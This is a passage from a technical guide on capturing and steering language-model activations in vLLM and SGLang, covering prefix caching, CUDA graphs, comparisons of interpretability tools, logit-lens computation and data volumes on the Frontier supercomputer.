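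Each data-parallel rank has its own flat tensor and request boundaries. Tensor-parallel ranks that share a batch have the same rows, so an edit to the residual stream must use the same row numbers on all of them. The last few rows of a capture may be extra, because vLLM's scheduler often runs slightly past the end of an answer.

Bookkeeping errors may appear only when several requests run at once. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, tracked which request had written each stored attention entry in SGLang, another open-source inference program. Their records looked correct with one request at a time, but in the first test with concurrent requests, 3.4% of reads appeared to come from another request's entries because two groups of entries used overlapping numbers. A useful test is to run a request alone, then in a mixed batch, and compare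 the captured activations, allowing for small rounding differences.

### Prompts that vLLM has seen before

With prefix caching, vLLM can reuse stored keys and values instead of recomputing them when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. According to *Fairway* (2026), vLLM stores keys and values in blocks of 16 tokens and reuses a block only if everything before it matches too.

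If two 100-token prompts share their first 70 tokens, the shared part contains four full 16-token blocks, so vLLM skips 64 tokens of the second prompt and a hook receives 36 rows instead of 100. If the second prompt is an exact repeat, vLLM skips 96 tokens and the hook receives four rows. An average meant to cover the whole prompt would then cover only its last four tokens.

Caching can also carry an edit from one run into another. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that vLLM identifies each cached block by a hash of the block's tokens, the previous block's hash, and extras such as image contents. The listed extras do not include activation edits, so if a hook steers layer 20, vLLM stores the altered keys and values from all later layers under the same hash as unsteered ones.

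Suppose a sweep runs the same 100-token prompt at steering strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the first run fills the cache. If the first run uses strength 0, the other three load unsteered keys and values for the first 96 tokens, so steering acts only on the last four prompt tokens and the answer. If the first run uses strength 4, all the later runs, including the one at strength 0, load keys and values computed at strength 4. The measured effect of steering would therefore depend on the order of the runs. Sending all four requests together does not solve this, because requests in the same batch can share cache blocks.

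Switching off prefix caching avoids both problems. Another option is vLLM's `cache_salt` setting, which is intended to keep users' data apart. vLLM adds the salt, a string, to the hash of the first block, which changes the hashes of all later blocks because each hash depends on the previous one. Using a different salt for each steering strength keeps the conditions apart while letting runs with identical edits share blocks. A capture needs a new salt for every request, because vLLM doesn't recompute reused blocks and their tokens' rows would be missing from the capture.

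### Long prompts and missing tokens

vLLM also splits long prompts into chunks so that they don't hold up other requests. With room for 4,096 tokens per step, a 10,000-token prompt takes three steps, of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,808 tokens. A hook that keeps only its latest result saves the last 1,808 tokens. One that saves the final row of each step, expecting the end of the prompt, also saves positions 4,095 and 8,191. An edit that depends on the average over the whole prompt cannot run during the first chunk, because the model hasn't processed the rest yet. The researcher has to compute the average in an earlier run.

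If GPU memory runs short, vLLM may discard a request's keys and values and recompute them later. During recomputation, it processes tokens the model already generated as if they were part of the prompt. A hook that steers only the answer should therefore identify the answer by token position.

vLLM's built-in feature for saving hidden states has a different gap. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a competing tool, points out that its documented method saves only prompt tokens. A researcher who needs the activations for an unsteered answer can send the prompt and answer together as a new prompt, with prefix caching off.

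### Why a Python hook does not run during replay

A forward pass consists of many small GPU operations. If the CPU launches them one at a time, the GPU can spend much of its time waiting, especially when it generates only a few tokens per step. To avoid this delay, vLLM runs the model at startup while CUDA records the GPU operations, including their tensor shapes and memory addresses, in a CUDA graph. Later steps replay the graph without rerunning the Python code that launched the operations.

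A hook added after the recording therefore never runs during replay. If the hook was already there, the recording includes the GPU operations that it launched, but not its Python logic:

| Code in the hook during recording | What happens during replay |
|---|---|
| Add a vector to row 2 | The addition repeats on row 2 at every step |
| Add the vector only if the request is C | The choice made during recording applies at every step |
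| Append the tensor to a Python list | Nothing; the list does not grow |

Wei and colleagues lost data this way when their probe, which sampled only some calls, stopped collecting once replay began. The probe still passed a check for missing data because the check counted samples from startup. They now compare counters on the CPU and GPU with the exact number of calls and replays they expect.

A recording works for only one tensor shape, so vLLM records graphs for a range of batch sizes and pads each batch to the next available size. The three tokens in step 2 of the example might run in a graph for four, so the last row belongs to no request and a capture should discard it. With data-parallel attention and expert parallelism, every rank has to take part in dispatch and combine, so vLLM also runs dummy batches on ranks that have no requests, and hooks there receive rows that belong to no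 prompt.

According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, vLLM by default uses one graph for the whole model when every request is generating text. For batches that include prompts, it uses a series of smaller graphs and runs attention between them. If no graph is large enough for the batch, it runs the model without one. A hook that works on a prompt may therefore fail once the model starts its answer, so both stages need testing.

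### Three ways to make hooks work with graphs

**Running without graphs** is the simplest option. Python runs at every step, so a hook can contain any code. The slowdown depends on how long the GPU waits for the CPU. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) reports tests on OpenAI's MoE model gpt-oss-120b with four GPUs and one prompt at a time. SGLang processed prompts 1.93 times as fast with a full graph as without one.

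**Splitting the graph** keeps most of that gain. In SGLang, a developer can mark a function that has to run in Python. Recording stops before the function and resumes after it in a new segment. The new segment always reads its input from the same memory address, so SGLang copies the function's result there at every step. Without the copy, the new segment would keep using the result from the recording. In the gpt-oss-120b tests, execution with split graphs was 1.70 times as fast as execution without graphs. Those graphs had breaks only where SGLang needed them, and a hook on every layer would add more.

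SGLang also has a debugging option that runs the whole model in Python but keeps the padding and fixed buffers. If a hook works with this option and fails without it, the recording is the likely cause.

**Building the hook into the graph** replaces its Python code with GPU operations that read from fixed buffers. For steering, the operation on each row r can be

hᵣ ← hᵣ + mᵣv

where the buffer m holds one strength per row. Between steps, ordinary Python code writes new values into m. To steer only C at strength 1 in the three-request example, it writes:

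| Step | Values of m, without padding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 |

The graph performs the same addition at every step, but only C changes. Any decision that depends on an activation from the current step must be made on the GPU, and the developer must fix the buffer sizes before recording the graph.

Captures can use the same approach. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe DMI-Lib, which adds a copying operation to the graph. The operation writes activations to a reserved buffer on the GPU, and a background process moves them to CPU memory. DMI-Lib keeps the request identifiers in a separate queue, in the same order as the activations, and matches the two afterwards. A small index buffer, which can change between steps, selects the requests to save.

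In tests on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time of offline batches. The overhead rises with the amount of data. Wei and colleagues found that a probe inside the graph reduced throughput by 0.94%, which was within the noise, when applied to one layer of a 28-layer model, and by 10.16% when applied to all 28.

Even a hook that only reads activations can slightly change the model's output. GPU compilers often merge neighbouring operations, and a capture between them forces the GPU to round and store the intermediate result. Yu and colleagues found that most hook positions in a small Qwen3 model left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on the queries and keys changed it at 16-bit, though not at 32-bit, precision.

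### ORIGAMI

ORIGAMI, the system that includes the FlashInspect attention kernel, builds complete interpretability methods into vLLM's graphs. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods to decide what ORIGAMI should support. They described each one by whether it reads or changes activations, what triggers it, where in a layer it acts and which layers it covers. They chose ten to represent all 20. By their grouping, seven of the 20 only read activations, eight always change them, and five change them only under some condition. Two of those five change routing in MoE models.

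A researcher describes a method in a few lines of Python, and ORIGAMI's compiler inserts the matching GPU operations into vLLM's model code before vLLM records its graphs. One such method makes the model refuse certain requests. At layer 12, the method compares each token's activation with a chosen direction. If they are similar enough, it adds a "refusal" vector at later layers, starting at layer 15. The operation at layer 12 writes the result of this comparison to a reserved area of GPU memory, and the later operations read it there, so the CPU is not involved.

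The compiler rejects a program whose condition depends on the edited layer or a later one. It also rejects programs that use locations the model does not expose. The exposed locations include the router scores and the output of the whole feed-forward block, but not the outputs of individual experts.

At run time, ORIGAMI keeps a bitmask with one bit for each combination of request and method, and refills it at every step to match the current batch. If C uses the refusal method and A and B do not, only C's bit for that method is set, wherever C's rows are. The bitmask does not solve the prefix-caching problem, however, and Blum and colleagues say that applying different methods to requests with a shared cached prefix is unsupported.

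ORIGAMI can also switch a method off for all requests by disabling its operations in the recorded graph. Under tensor parallelism, it does this on every rank. Switching takes microseconds, compared with 28 seconds to restart vLLM with Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, six active methods together reduced throughput by 9.7%. After ORIGAMI switched them all off, throughput matched that of unmodified vLLM.

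Blum and colleagues ran the main speed tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Each run used 250 prompts, with 512 tokens of input and 128 of output. Across nine of the ten methods, each running alone, the mean throughput loss was 1.84%. They also compared ORIGAMI with NNsight and TransformerLens, two research libraries that run without CUDA graphs. The table shows how much steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the average time between output tokens:

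| System | Increase in time between tokens |
|---|---|
| ORIGAMI | 1.2% |
| NNsight | 154% |
| TransformerLens | 443% |

The tenth method, sparse autoencoders, adds much more overhead. These are extra networks that translate activations into a large set of features, and their weights can take up several gigabytes. On one layer they increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and on five layers by 13.5% to 42.8%. Throughput fell by up to 29.9%, partly because the autoencoders left less memory for keys and values. ORIGAMI can return that memory to vLLM when a researcher switches the autoencoders off. In a test on Llama 3.1 70B, disabling their operations raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning their 11.5 GB of memory per GPU raised it by another 20%.

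All these tests used tensor parallelism on two to eight A100 GPUs. The only MoE model named was Mixtral, which is small enough to run on two of those GPUs. The results therefore provide little evidence about expert parallelism across several machines, which Blum and colleagues did not test. They also did not test pipeline parallelism, where a condition and the edit that depends on it can be in different stages.

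### EasySteer and vLLM Hook

*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering tool that wraps each of vLLM's transformer layers as the model loads. Researchers can limit an edit to certain tokens or positions, or to either the prompt or the answer. They can also apply several vectors in one run, and read and change router scores in MoE models.

EasySteer has two modes that work with CUDA graphs. The `in_graph` mode handles simple steering with one vector inside the full graph, and Blum and colleagues found its overhead similar to ORIGAMI's. More complex edits use the `split` mode, which runs Python code between graph segments. They report that this reduces throughput by up to 39%. They say the `in_graph` mode cannot change router scores or make steering depend on an activation, which rules it out for many MoE experiments.

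Reported throughput losses for EasySteer without graphs differ widely. Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 6.5% for long outputs when they steered every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Blum and colleagues measured losses of 56% to 82% for four methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of baseline probably explains much of the gap. Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer with vLLM running with graphs. Xu and colleagues' unsteered baseline seems to have run without them, because it produced 68 tokens per second for a single prompt, about a third of what the GPU's memory speed would allow.

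vLLM Hook, the IBM plug-in that can save queries and keys, changed its approach in version 1. Ko and colleagues describe this version in a report dated November 4, 2026. It has three main components, for capturing hidden states, capturing queries and keys, and steering. By default, all three now work inside vLLM's graphs. The query-key component, for example, writes to a fixed buffer for each layer. Before each step, the plug-in records which requests are in the batch, and afterwards it empties the buffers and assigns the contents to those requests. Each request can choose its own layers to capture, or its own steering vector, strength and layers. Ordinary PyTorch hooks are still available, but they run only without graphs.

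Older speed comparisons do not reflect this change. Yu and colleagues tested vLLM Hook in a paper from May 2026, six months before the version 1 report. At one request per second, vLLM Hook took 10 to 15 times as long as unmodified vLLM to produce the first token, and five to eight times as long per output token. They attributed the slowdown to copies to CPU memory that held up the model and prevented graph replay. Version 1 restores replay, but Ko and colleagues do not report how much slowdown remains.

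## What existing software supports and how fast it runs

Several tools gather slices, match activations to requests, or synchronize ranks. None documents support for every way of sharding a model and every location in a layer. Their speeds in published tests differ by a factor of more than 40, but much of the difference comes from the underlying inference engine and the choice of baseline.

### FlexModel: gathering the whole tensor

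*FlexModel* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2023) introduced a package that lets a researcher write an editing function as if the model ran on a single device. The researcher names a module, supplies the function and gives the full size of any dimension that may be split. When the model reaches that module, FlexModel gathers the tensor, edits it and splits it again, much as in the earlier tensor-parallel example. But it also joins the tensors from the data-parallel copies. Rank 0 then saves the joined tensor in CPU memory and is the only rank to run the researcher's function.

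Joining the data-parallel copies puts all their prompts in one batch, so the function can copy an activation from one prompt to another even if the two were on different copies of the model. An edit that adds random noise needs no shared seed, because the function runs only once. FlexModel collects the saved activations from all pipeline stages on rank 0, but it does not gather across stages for an edit, because each activation belongs to a single stage.

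FlexModel joins slices but probably does not add up partial sums, so hooks on split projections should come after the all-reduce.

To test the package, Choi and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B on four A100 GPUs and looked for induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The prompt was a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once, so at each token in the second half, an induction head should place most of its attention 49 tokens back. Several heads in the middle layers did. The test used fully sharded data parallelism, which stores the weights in pieces but reassembles each layer's weights before running it. Every GPU therefore computed all the heads for its own prompts, so the test did not involve joining heads from different ranks.

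The timing test did use tensor parallelism. Choi and colleagues built a model of 32 linear layers, each 4,096 wide, on four A100s and put a hook on every layer. Half of the layers split their outputs across the GPUs, so FlexModel had to gather them.

| What the hooks do | Time per step | Compared with no hooks |
|---|---|---|
| No hooks | 0.124 s | 1 |
| Gather, and keep the result on the GPU | 0.402 s | 3.2 times as long |
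| Gather, and copy to ordinary CPU memory | 6.071 s | 49 times as long |
| Gather, and copy through pinned CPU memory | 2.632 s | 21 times as long |

The operating system keeps pinned memory in a fixed place, so the GPU can copy to it directly. Even with pinned memory, moving activations to the CPU took far longer than gathering them. A study that hooks one or two layers of a real model would lose much less time, because most of the computation would have no hooks. Still, because these copies are slow, later tools try to keep them from delaying the model.

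FlexModel arranges GPUs in a grid with tensor, pipeline and data dimensions but no expert dimension, so joining the ranks' tensors inside an MoE layer would not restore the original token order. The package is now mainly of historical interest, although it is one of the few tools with hooks for the backward pass.

### NNsight: running the researcher's code alongside the model

With NNsight, a researcher writes ordinary Python inside a block, and the library runs it as the forward pass reaches each point. This example patches one token in GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI:

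```
with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    model.transformer.h[6].output[:, pos] = donor   # saved in an earlier run
    scores = model.output.logits[:, -1].save()      # scores for the next token
```

Once layer 6 has finished, the first line inside the block overwrites the vector at position `pos`, and the later layers use the new value. The researcher must write the lines in the order the model computes the values, and must explicitly save anything needed after the block ends.

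NNsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, works with any PyTorch model. It can take gradients with respect to an activation, run several prompts in one pass with separate code for each, and intervene at each generation step. It also has a wrapper for vLLM. On a tensor-parallel model, NNsight gathers split tensors before the researcher's code runs and splits them again afterwards. This lets the code refer to head 70 by its number in the whole model, but it requires extra communication.

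Some of these features cannot be used together. Gradients work with ordinary PyTorch models but not with vLLM. Running Python at every step also prevents the use of full CUDA graphs, which helps explain the large slowdown that Blum and colleagues measured for NNsight.

Support for other kinds of parallelism is uncertain. In April 2026, the developers of vLLM-Lens reported that NNsight's vLLM wrapper had recently gained tensor parallelism, lacked pipeline parallelism and worked with only one release of vLLM. That last limit can rule out new models, which often need a newer release. NNsight's description of version 0.8.4 does not mention pipeline or expert parallelism, so a researcher who needs either should test it on a small model first.

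### NDIF: sending the experiment to a hosted model

A researcher without a cluster can run the same code on a shared one. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a public service that keeps large models loaded and runs NNsight experiments on them. Adding `remote=True` to the block sends the experiment to NDIF.

In the 2025 design, NNsight turned the researcher's code into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the connections between them. NDIF ran this graph on every tensor-parallel part of a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, gathered the results and returned only the values the researcher asked to save. vLLM-Lens's developers found the graph approach hard to debug. NNsight 0.8.4 instead runs the researcher's Python code interleaved with the forward pass.

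Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with an ordinary supercomputer and with Petals, which spreads a model's layers over computers that different people contribute. On the supercomputer, the time to set up an experiment grew almost in proportion to the model's size, because each job had to load the weights. NDIF avoided this wait. NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations, which the researchers attributed to less communication.

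NDIF runs on the H200 and A40 GPUs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, access is free for researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Many users share each loaded model, and a single task may take only a fraction of a second.

The list of hosted models changes, so researchers should check NDIF's status page before planning a study around a particular model. In April 2026, NDIF offered several sizes of Llama 3.1 and what it called DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, showed Llama 3.1 405B and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, and NDIF offered to load other models and training checkpoints on demand. The DeepSeek-R1 entry is ambiguous because the name covers both a 671-billion-parameter model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3 and several much smaller dense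 models that DeepSeek trained on the larger model's output.

Anyone who qualifies for NDIF will probably find it the easiest option for Llama 3.1 405B. Its April pages did not list any of the trillion-parameter models that the UK AI Security Institute and others have studied.

### vLLM-Lens: residual-stream access on several machines

The UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens in April 2026 because its researchers could not run models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 at a reasonable speed with existing tools. The plug-in uses vLLM for batching and parallelism and adds two operations: saving the residual stream and adding vectors to it.

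With *vLLM-Lens*, a researcher requests activation saving or steering separately for each prompt. A request can name the layers whose activations should be saved, or supply a steering vector and its layers, strength and token positions. The software can also match the vector's norm to that of the activation at that point. Within the same batch, it can steer one prompt, save activations from another and run a third normally.

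This combination suits activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations. The researcher saves an activation from one prompt, then writes a second prompt containing a question about it and a placeholder token, where vLLM-Lens inserts the saved vector. The second request also loads a small set of extra weights that turns the model into an oracle. Both steps can use the same running copy of the model, which saves a lot of time when that copy takes up sixteen GPUs.

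vLLM-Lens has no built-in access to attention heads, router scores or expert outputs. Adding this access requires editing the plug-in's source code, which its developers describe as easy for a coding agent. When running on several machines, vLLM by default uses Ray, a library for running Python across machines, to start its workers, and vLLM-Lens has to be installed in every worker's Python environment.

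#### Speed on one GPU

The developers timed 1,000 completions of prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. They used OPT-30B, a dense model from Meta, and each tool had to save the residual stream at one layer for every token.

| Compared with | vLLM-Lens was faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers with hooks | 8.1 |
| NNsight 0.6.3 with vLLM | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

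Most of the advantage over Transformers comes from vLLM itself. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM without capture, so plain vLLM would have been roughly ten times as fast as Transformers on this task. The developers tried to make the comparison fair by adjusting the batch size for each slower library. For Transformers and TransformerLens, they started at 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory. For NNsight with vLLM, they calculated the most efficient size by hand. But they had tuned vLLM-Lens on Isambard, the British cluster used for the tests, and they acknowledge that this may have favoured it.

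The factor of 10.6 is too out of date to guide a choice between the tools, because NNsight has gone from version 0.6.3 to 0.8.4 since the comparison. The developers attribute most of the gap to problems that an NNsight update, then pending, addressed. In a provisional test of that update, the two tools were equally fast on one GPU, and NNsight was 1.9 times slower on four GPUs with tensor parallelism.

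#### Speed on several machines

For larger models, the developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. The last column is the time multiplied by the number of GPUs in use.

| Model | Machines | Pipeline stages | Tensor-parallel ranks per stage | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
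| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5, in FP8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4:26 | 71 |

Probing a trillion-parameter model on a few hundred samples therefore takes minutes on hardware that many university clusters have. That is the most useful result in the table, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with any other tool.

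The figures are less useful for judging how time grows with model size. GLM-5 took more than twice as many GPU-minutes as DeepSeek V3.2, although it has only about a tenth more parameters. The two runs also used different numbers of stages, and the developers do not explain the difference in GPU-minutes. The table includes no run without capture, so the plug-in's own overhead on several machines is unknown. It also includes no competing tool, because NNsight's vLLM version ran out of memory in the developers' multi-machine tests.

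The runs in the table also do not test expert parallelism. The developers list it as a supported feature but give no expert-parallel degree for any run. The DeepSeek V3.2 run divides its sixteen GPUs into four stages of four ranks, with one stage per machine. vLLM would spread a layer's experts over at most the four GPUs of one stage, so dispatch and combine would stay within one machine. Testing the sixteen-way DeepSeek arrangement used earlier, in which tokens do cross between machines, would need a different set-up. Since vLLM-Lens reads the stream only after combine, there is no obvious reason for it to fail in that arrangement.

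### Capturing billions of tokens, or more kinds of activation

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data than training a probe. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company captured one layer's residual stream for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, to train a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire modified SGLang and reached 14,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs. At that rate, ten machines would capture all 3 billion tokens in about six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware.

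Goodfire simplified the work in two ways. First, it used existing text, so the model only had to process prompts, which is much faster than generating tokens one at a time. This also let Goodfire leave out CUDA graphs, which mainly help with generation. Second, it read the residual stream after the all-reduce, so it didn't have to gather activations.

The speed comes from keeping slow copies out of the forward pass. The model's process only copies each activation to a reserved buffer on the same GPU and puts a small record in a queue. A separate thread waits for that copy to finish, then moves the data to pinned CPU memory. Another thread sorts the rows by request, restores the token positions of prompts that SGLang split into chunks, compresses the data and writes it to disk. In the FlexModel test, by contrast, each copy to the CPU blocked the forward pass.

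Goodfire later built steering on the same system and used it to change Kimi's written reasoning as the model generated it. The account gives no speed for steering.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, released a more general tool in August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes an engine based on vLLM with 34 standard points for reading and writing activations. Each point has the same name in every supported model, including models with several residual streams. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and generation about seven times as fast in a demonstration of one analysis method. As with vLLM-Lens, a comparison with Transformers mostly measures the advantage of vLLM.

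Lin's team also compared the outputs for more than 50 models with those of other tools and found errors in several of those tools. Comparing outputs with a second implementation is a good check on any capture code, because many of the mistakes described so far produce plausible numbers. Lin does not state in the announcement which kinds of parallelism the engine supports.

### Postponing the logit lens until generation ends

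The logit lens turns an intermediate activation into a prediction. It takes the residual stream h after some layer and treats it as if it were the model's final state:

z = U · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's final norm, U is the final projection, and z contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying this to each layer in turn shows how the model's prediction develops.

The scores take up much more space than the activations. In Llama 3.1 70B, h has 8,192 numbers and z has 128,256. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, therefore save only the activations during generation and compute the scores afterwards. For 1,500 tokens and 80 layers, at two bytes per number:

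saved activations: 1,500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB

full scores: 1,500 × 80 × 128,256 × 2 bytes = 30.8 GB

Their system also saves the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which brings the activations to 5.9 GB. After the model finishes, the system projects one layer's activations at a time and keeps only the top few tokens. One layer's scores take less than 0.4 GB, and the system can discard them before starting the next layer.

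Saving activations to disk for later analysis would be even more useful with pipeline parallelism, which Desai and colleagues did not test. The final projection is on the last stage, so applying the logit lens during generation would mean sending every early layer's residual stream there or copying the projection to every stage. Analysis of saved activations can run on any machine that can read them.

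This system applies the softmax only to the top k scores, so the reported probabilities always add up to one. With k = 3 and top scores of 5, 4 and 3, it reports 67%, 24% and 9%, even if thousands of other tokens score nearly 3. Predictions from early layers are often spread over many tokens, so they can look far more certain than they are. Saving the softmax denominator for the whole vocabulary, one extra number per token and layer, would solve this.

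#### The 41-fold speed-up

Desai and colleagues report that their method is up to about 41 times as fast as an existing tool, LogitLens4LLMs, which they reimplemented. The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B on one machine with four RTX A6000 GPUs:

| Tokens generated | Baseline | Postponed projection | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 166 s | 4 s | 41.5 |
| 300 | 498 s | 15 s | 33.2 |
| 500 | 833 s | 20 s | 41.7 |

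The baseline re-runs the model for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, so avoiding the repeated runs could by itself account for most of the 33- to 42-fold speed-up. A researcher whose hooks already save every layer in a single pass is unlikely to see a similar gain. The baseline's hardware is also unclear, because the description of the method mentions a single GPU while the timing table lists four.

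With every layer captured, Llama 3.1 70B produced about 20 tokens per second on four A6000 GPUs. To generate one token, each GPU has to read its share of the weights, about 35 GB, at no more than 768 GB per second. This limits the model to about 22 tokens per second for one prompt, so capture seems to slow it only slightly. The 8-billion-parameter model should run far faster on the same GPUs but reached only 20 to 25 tokens per second, so something other than reading weights must have limited it. There is no run without capture to compare against, so it is unclear whether the hooks were responsible.

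Some of the paper's other numbers are unreliable. The time for 1,500 tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model is 75 seconds in the text but 61 in a table. Finishing in 61 seconds would require a speed above the limit just calculated. The steering results include layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The paper uses a standard steering method that adds a scaled difference between two activations to a layer's attention output. For Llama 3.1 70B, steering worked best at layer 35 and had little effect in early layers.

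All five models in the paper are dense, and all tests ran on one machine. Postponing the projection doesn't require a dense model or a single machine, because the logit lens uses only the residual stream. A hook can read that stream after the combine step in an MoE layer as easily as after the all-reduce in a dense one.

### Comparing the tools

The table covers the tools above and the three vLLM-based systems from the previous section. "Tested" means someone has published a test, and "stated" means the developers document the feature without a published test. "No" means the feature is absent unless the researcher adds it, and "unknown" means the tool's papers and documentation, as described here, are not enough to tell. Gradients are a "no" for the systems that run only inside vLLM because vLLM does not record them.

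| Tool | Tensor parallel | Pipeline parallel | Expert parallel | Several machines | Attention heads | Router | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexModel | tested | stated | unknown | stated | tested | unknown | stated |
| NNsight, own hardware | tested | unknown | unknown | unknown | stated | stated, as a PyTorch module | stated, but not with vLLM |
| NDIF | stated | unknown | unknown | unknown | stated | unknown | stated |
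| vLLM-Lens | tested | tested | stated | tested | no | no | no |
| Desai and colleagues | tested | unknown | unknown | unknown | no | no | no |
| interp-engine | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| ORIGAMI | tested | unknown | unknown | unknown | tested | stated | no |
| vLLM Hook | stated | unknown | unknown | unknown | stated | unknown | no |
| EasySteer | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | stated | no |

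For residual-stream probes and steering across several machines, vLLM-Lens is the only tool here with published results. None of these tools has documentation for both router access and multi-machine use, so a researcher who wants to change the routing of DeepSeek-V3 in the sixteen-GPU arrangement will have to extend one of them. The easiest options are probably to add a router hook to vLLM-Lens or to write a new worker for vLLM Hook, whose maintainers invite such additions. In either case, the hook should run on each token's own rank.

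## Data volumes, supercomputer networks and the cost of a patching sweep

The computing resources needed for an experiment on a large model depend mostly on how much data the researcher saves and how many times they run the model. They can estimate both from the model's dimensions before requesting time on a supercomputer.

### Bytes per token

At 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes. Saving the residual stream after every layer therefore takes, for each token:

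DeepSeek-V3: 61 layers × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 0.87 MB

Llama 3.1 405B: 126 layers × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 4.1 MB

The same arithmetic gives the size of other captures. Each row covers all layers that have the activation.

| Saved for one token | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.87 MB | 4.1 MB |
| Head outputs, before the output projection | 2.0 MB | 4.1 MB |
| Each head's separate contribution to the stream | 112 MB | 528 MB |
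| Keys and values (latents in DeepSeek-V3) | 0.07 MB | 0.52 MB |
| Outputs of the selected routed experts | 6.7 MB | none |
| Router scores for all experts | 0.03 MB | none |
| Selected expert numbers | 464 bytes | none |

DeepSeek-V3 selects eight experts per token in each of 58 layers, or 464 choices per token in total. Each expert number is between 0 and 255, so it fits in one byte. Inference software usually stores these numbers as wider integers, so the capture code has to convert them to single bytes.

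Routing decisions take only 1.4 KB per token with 16-bit gate weights, so it makes sense to save them in every experiment. Saving the experts' shared input and recomputing their outputs later takes 0.83 MB per token across the 58 layers, an eighth of the space the outputs need. Saving the head outputs and multiplying them by the output projection later takes less space than saving the head contributions, by a factor of 56 in DeepSeek-V3 and 128 in Llama.

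Recomputation works best for a few chosen layers. The routed experts of one DeepSeek-V3 layer take about 23 GB at 16 bits, which fits on one large GPU. Recomputing expert outputs in all 58 layers means loading almost the whole model, so it is simpler to run the model again.

### How many Frontier nodes each model needs

Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, shows what these volumes mean in practice. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier User Guide*, each node has four AMD MI250X cards. Each card appears to software as two GPUs with 64 GB of memory each, so a node has eight GPUs and 512 GB of GPU memory, plus 512 GB of CPU memory. The MI250X has no hardware for FP8 arithmetic, so 16-bit weights are the natural choice.

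Llama 3.1 405B: 810 GB ÷ 512 GB = 1.6, so at least 2 nodes

DeepSeek-V3: 1,342 GB ÷ 512 GB = 2.6, so at least 3 nodes

Three nodes have barely enough memory for DeepSeek-V3. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.5 billion parameters in each MoE layer, or 23 GB. In a three-stage pipeline, at least one stage must hold 20 of the 58 MoE layers. These take 460 GB and leave about 6 GB per GPU for everything else.

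Four nodes have enough memory in total to hold the model, but not if they use data-parallel attention. In that arrangement, each GPU stores a full 34 GB copy of the weights outside the routed experts. On four nodes, each GPU would also hold eight experts per layer, which take another 41 GB, and the total of 75 GB exceeds the GPU's 64 GB. Using eight nodes lowers the total to 55 GB per GPU. A researcher with only four nodes can instead use tensor parallelism within each node to split the non-expert weights, which lowers the total to about 45 GB.

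### Moving a 1,000-token capture

The guide also gives peak speeds for the links within and between nodes, and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Frontier Architecture Overview* confirms those for the network and CPU links. The table shows how long it would take to move a 1,000-token capture over each path.

| Path | Peak speed | DeepSeek-V3 stream, 0.87 GB | Llama stream, 4.1 GB | DeepSeek-V3 expert outputs, 6.7 GB |
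|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two GPUs on one card | 200 GB/s | 4 ms | 21 ms | 33 ms |
| Between GPUs on different cards, slowest link | 50 GB/s | 17 ms | 83 ms | 133 ms |
| One GPU to CPU memory | 36 GB/s | 24 ms | 115 ms | 185 ms |
| Between nodes, all four network ports | 100 GB/s | 9 ms | 41 ms | 67 ms |
| Between nodes, one network port | 25 GB/s | 35 ms | 165 ms | 266 ms |
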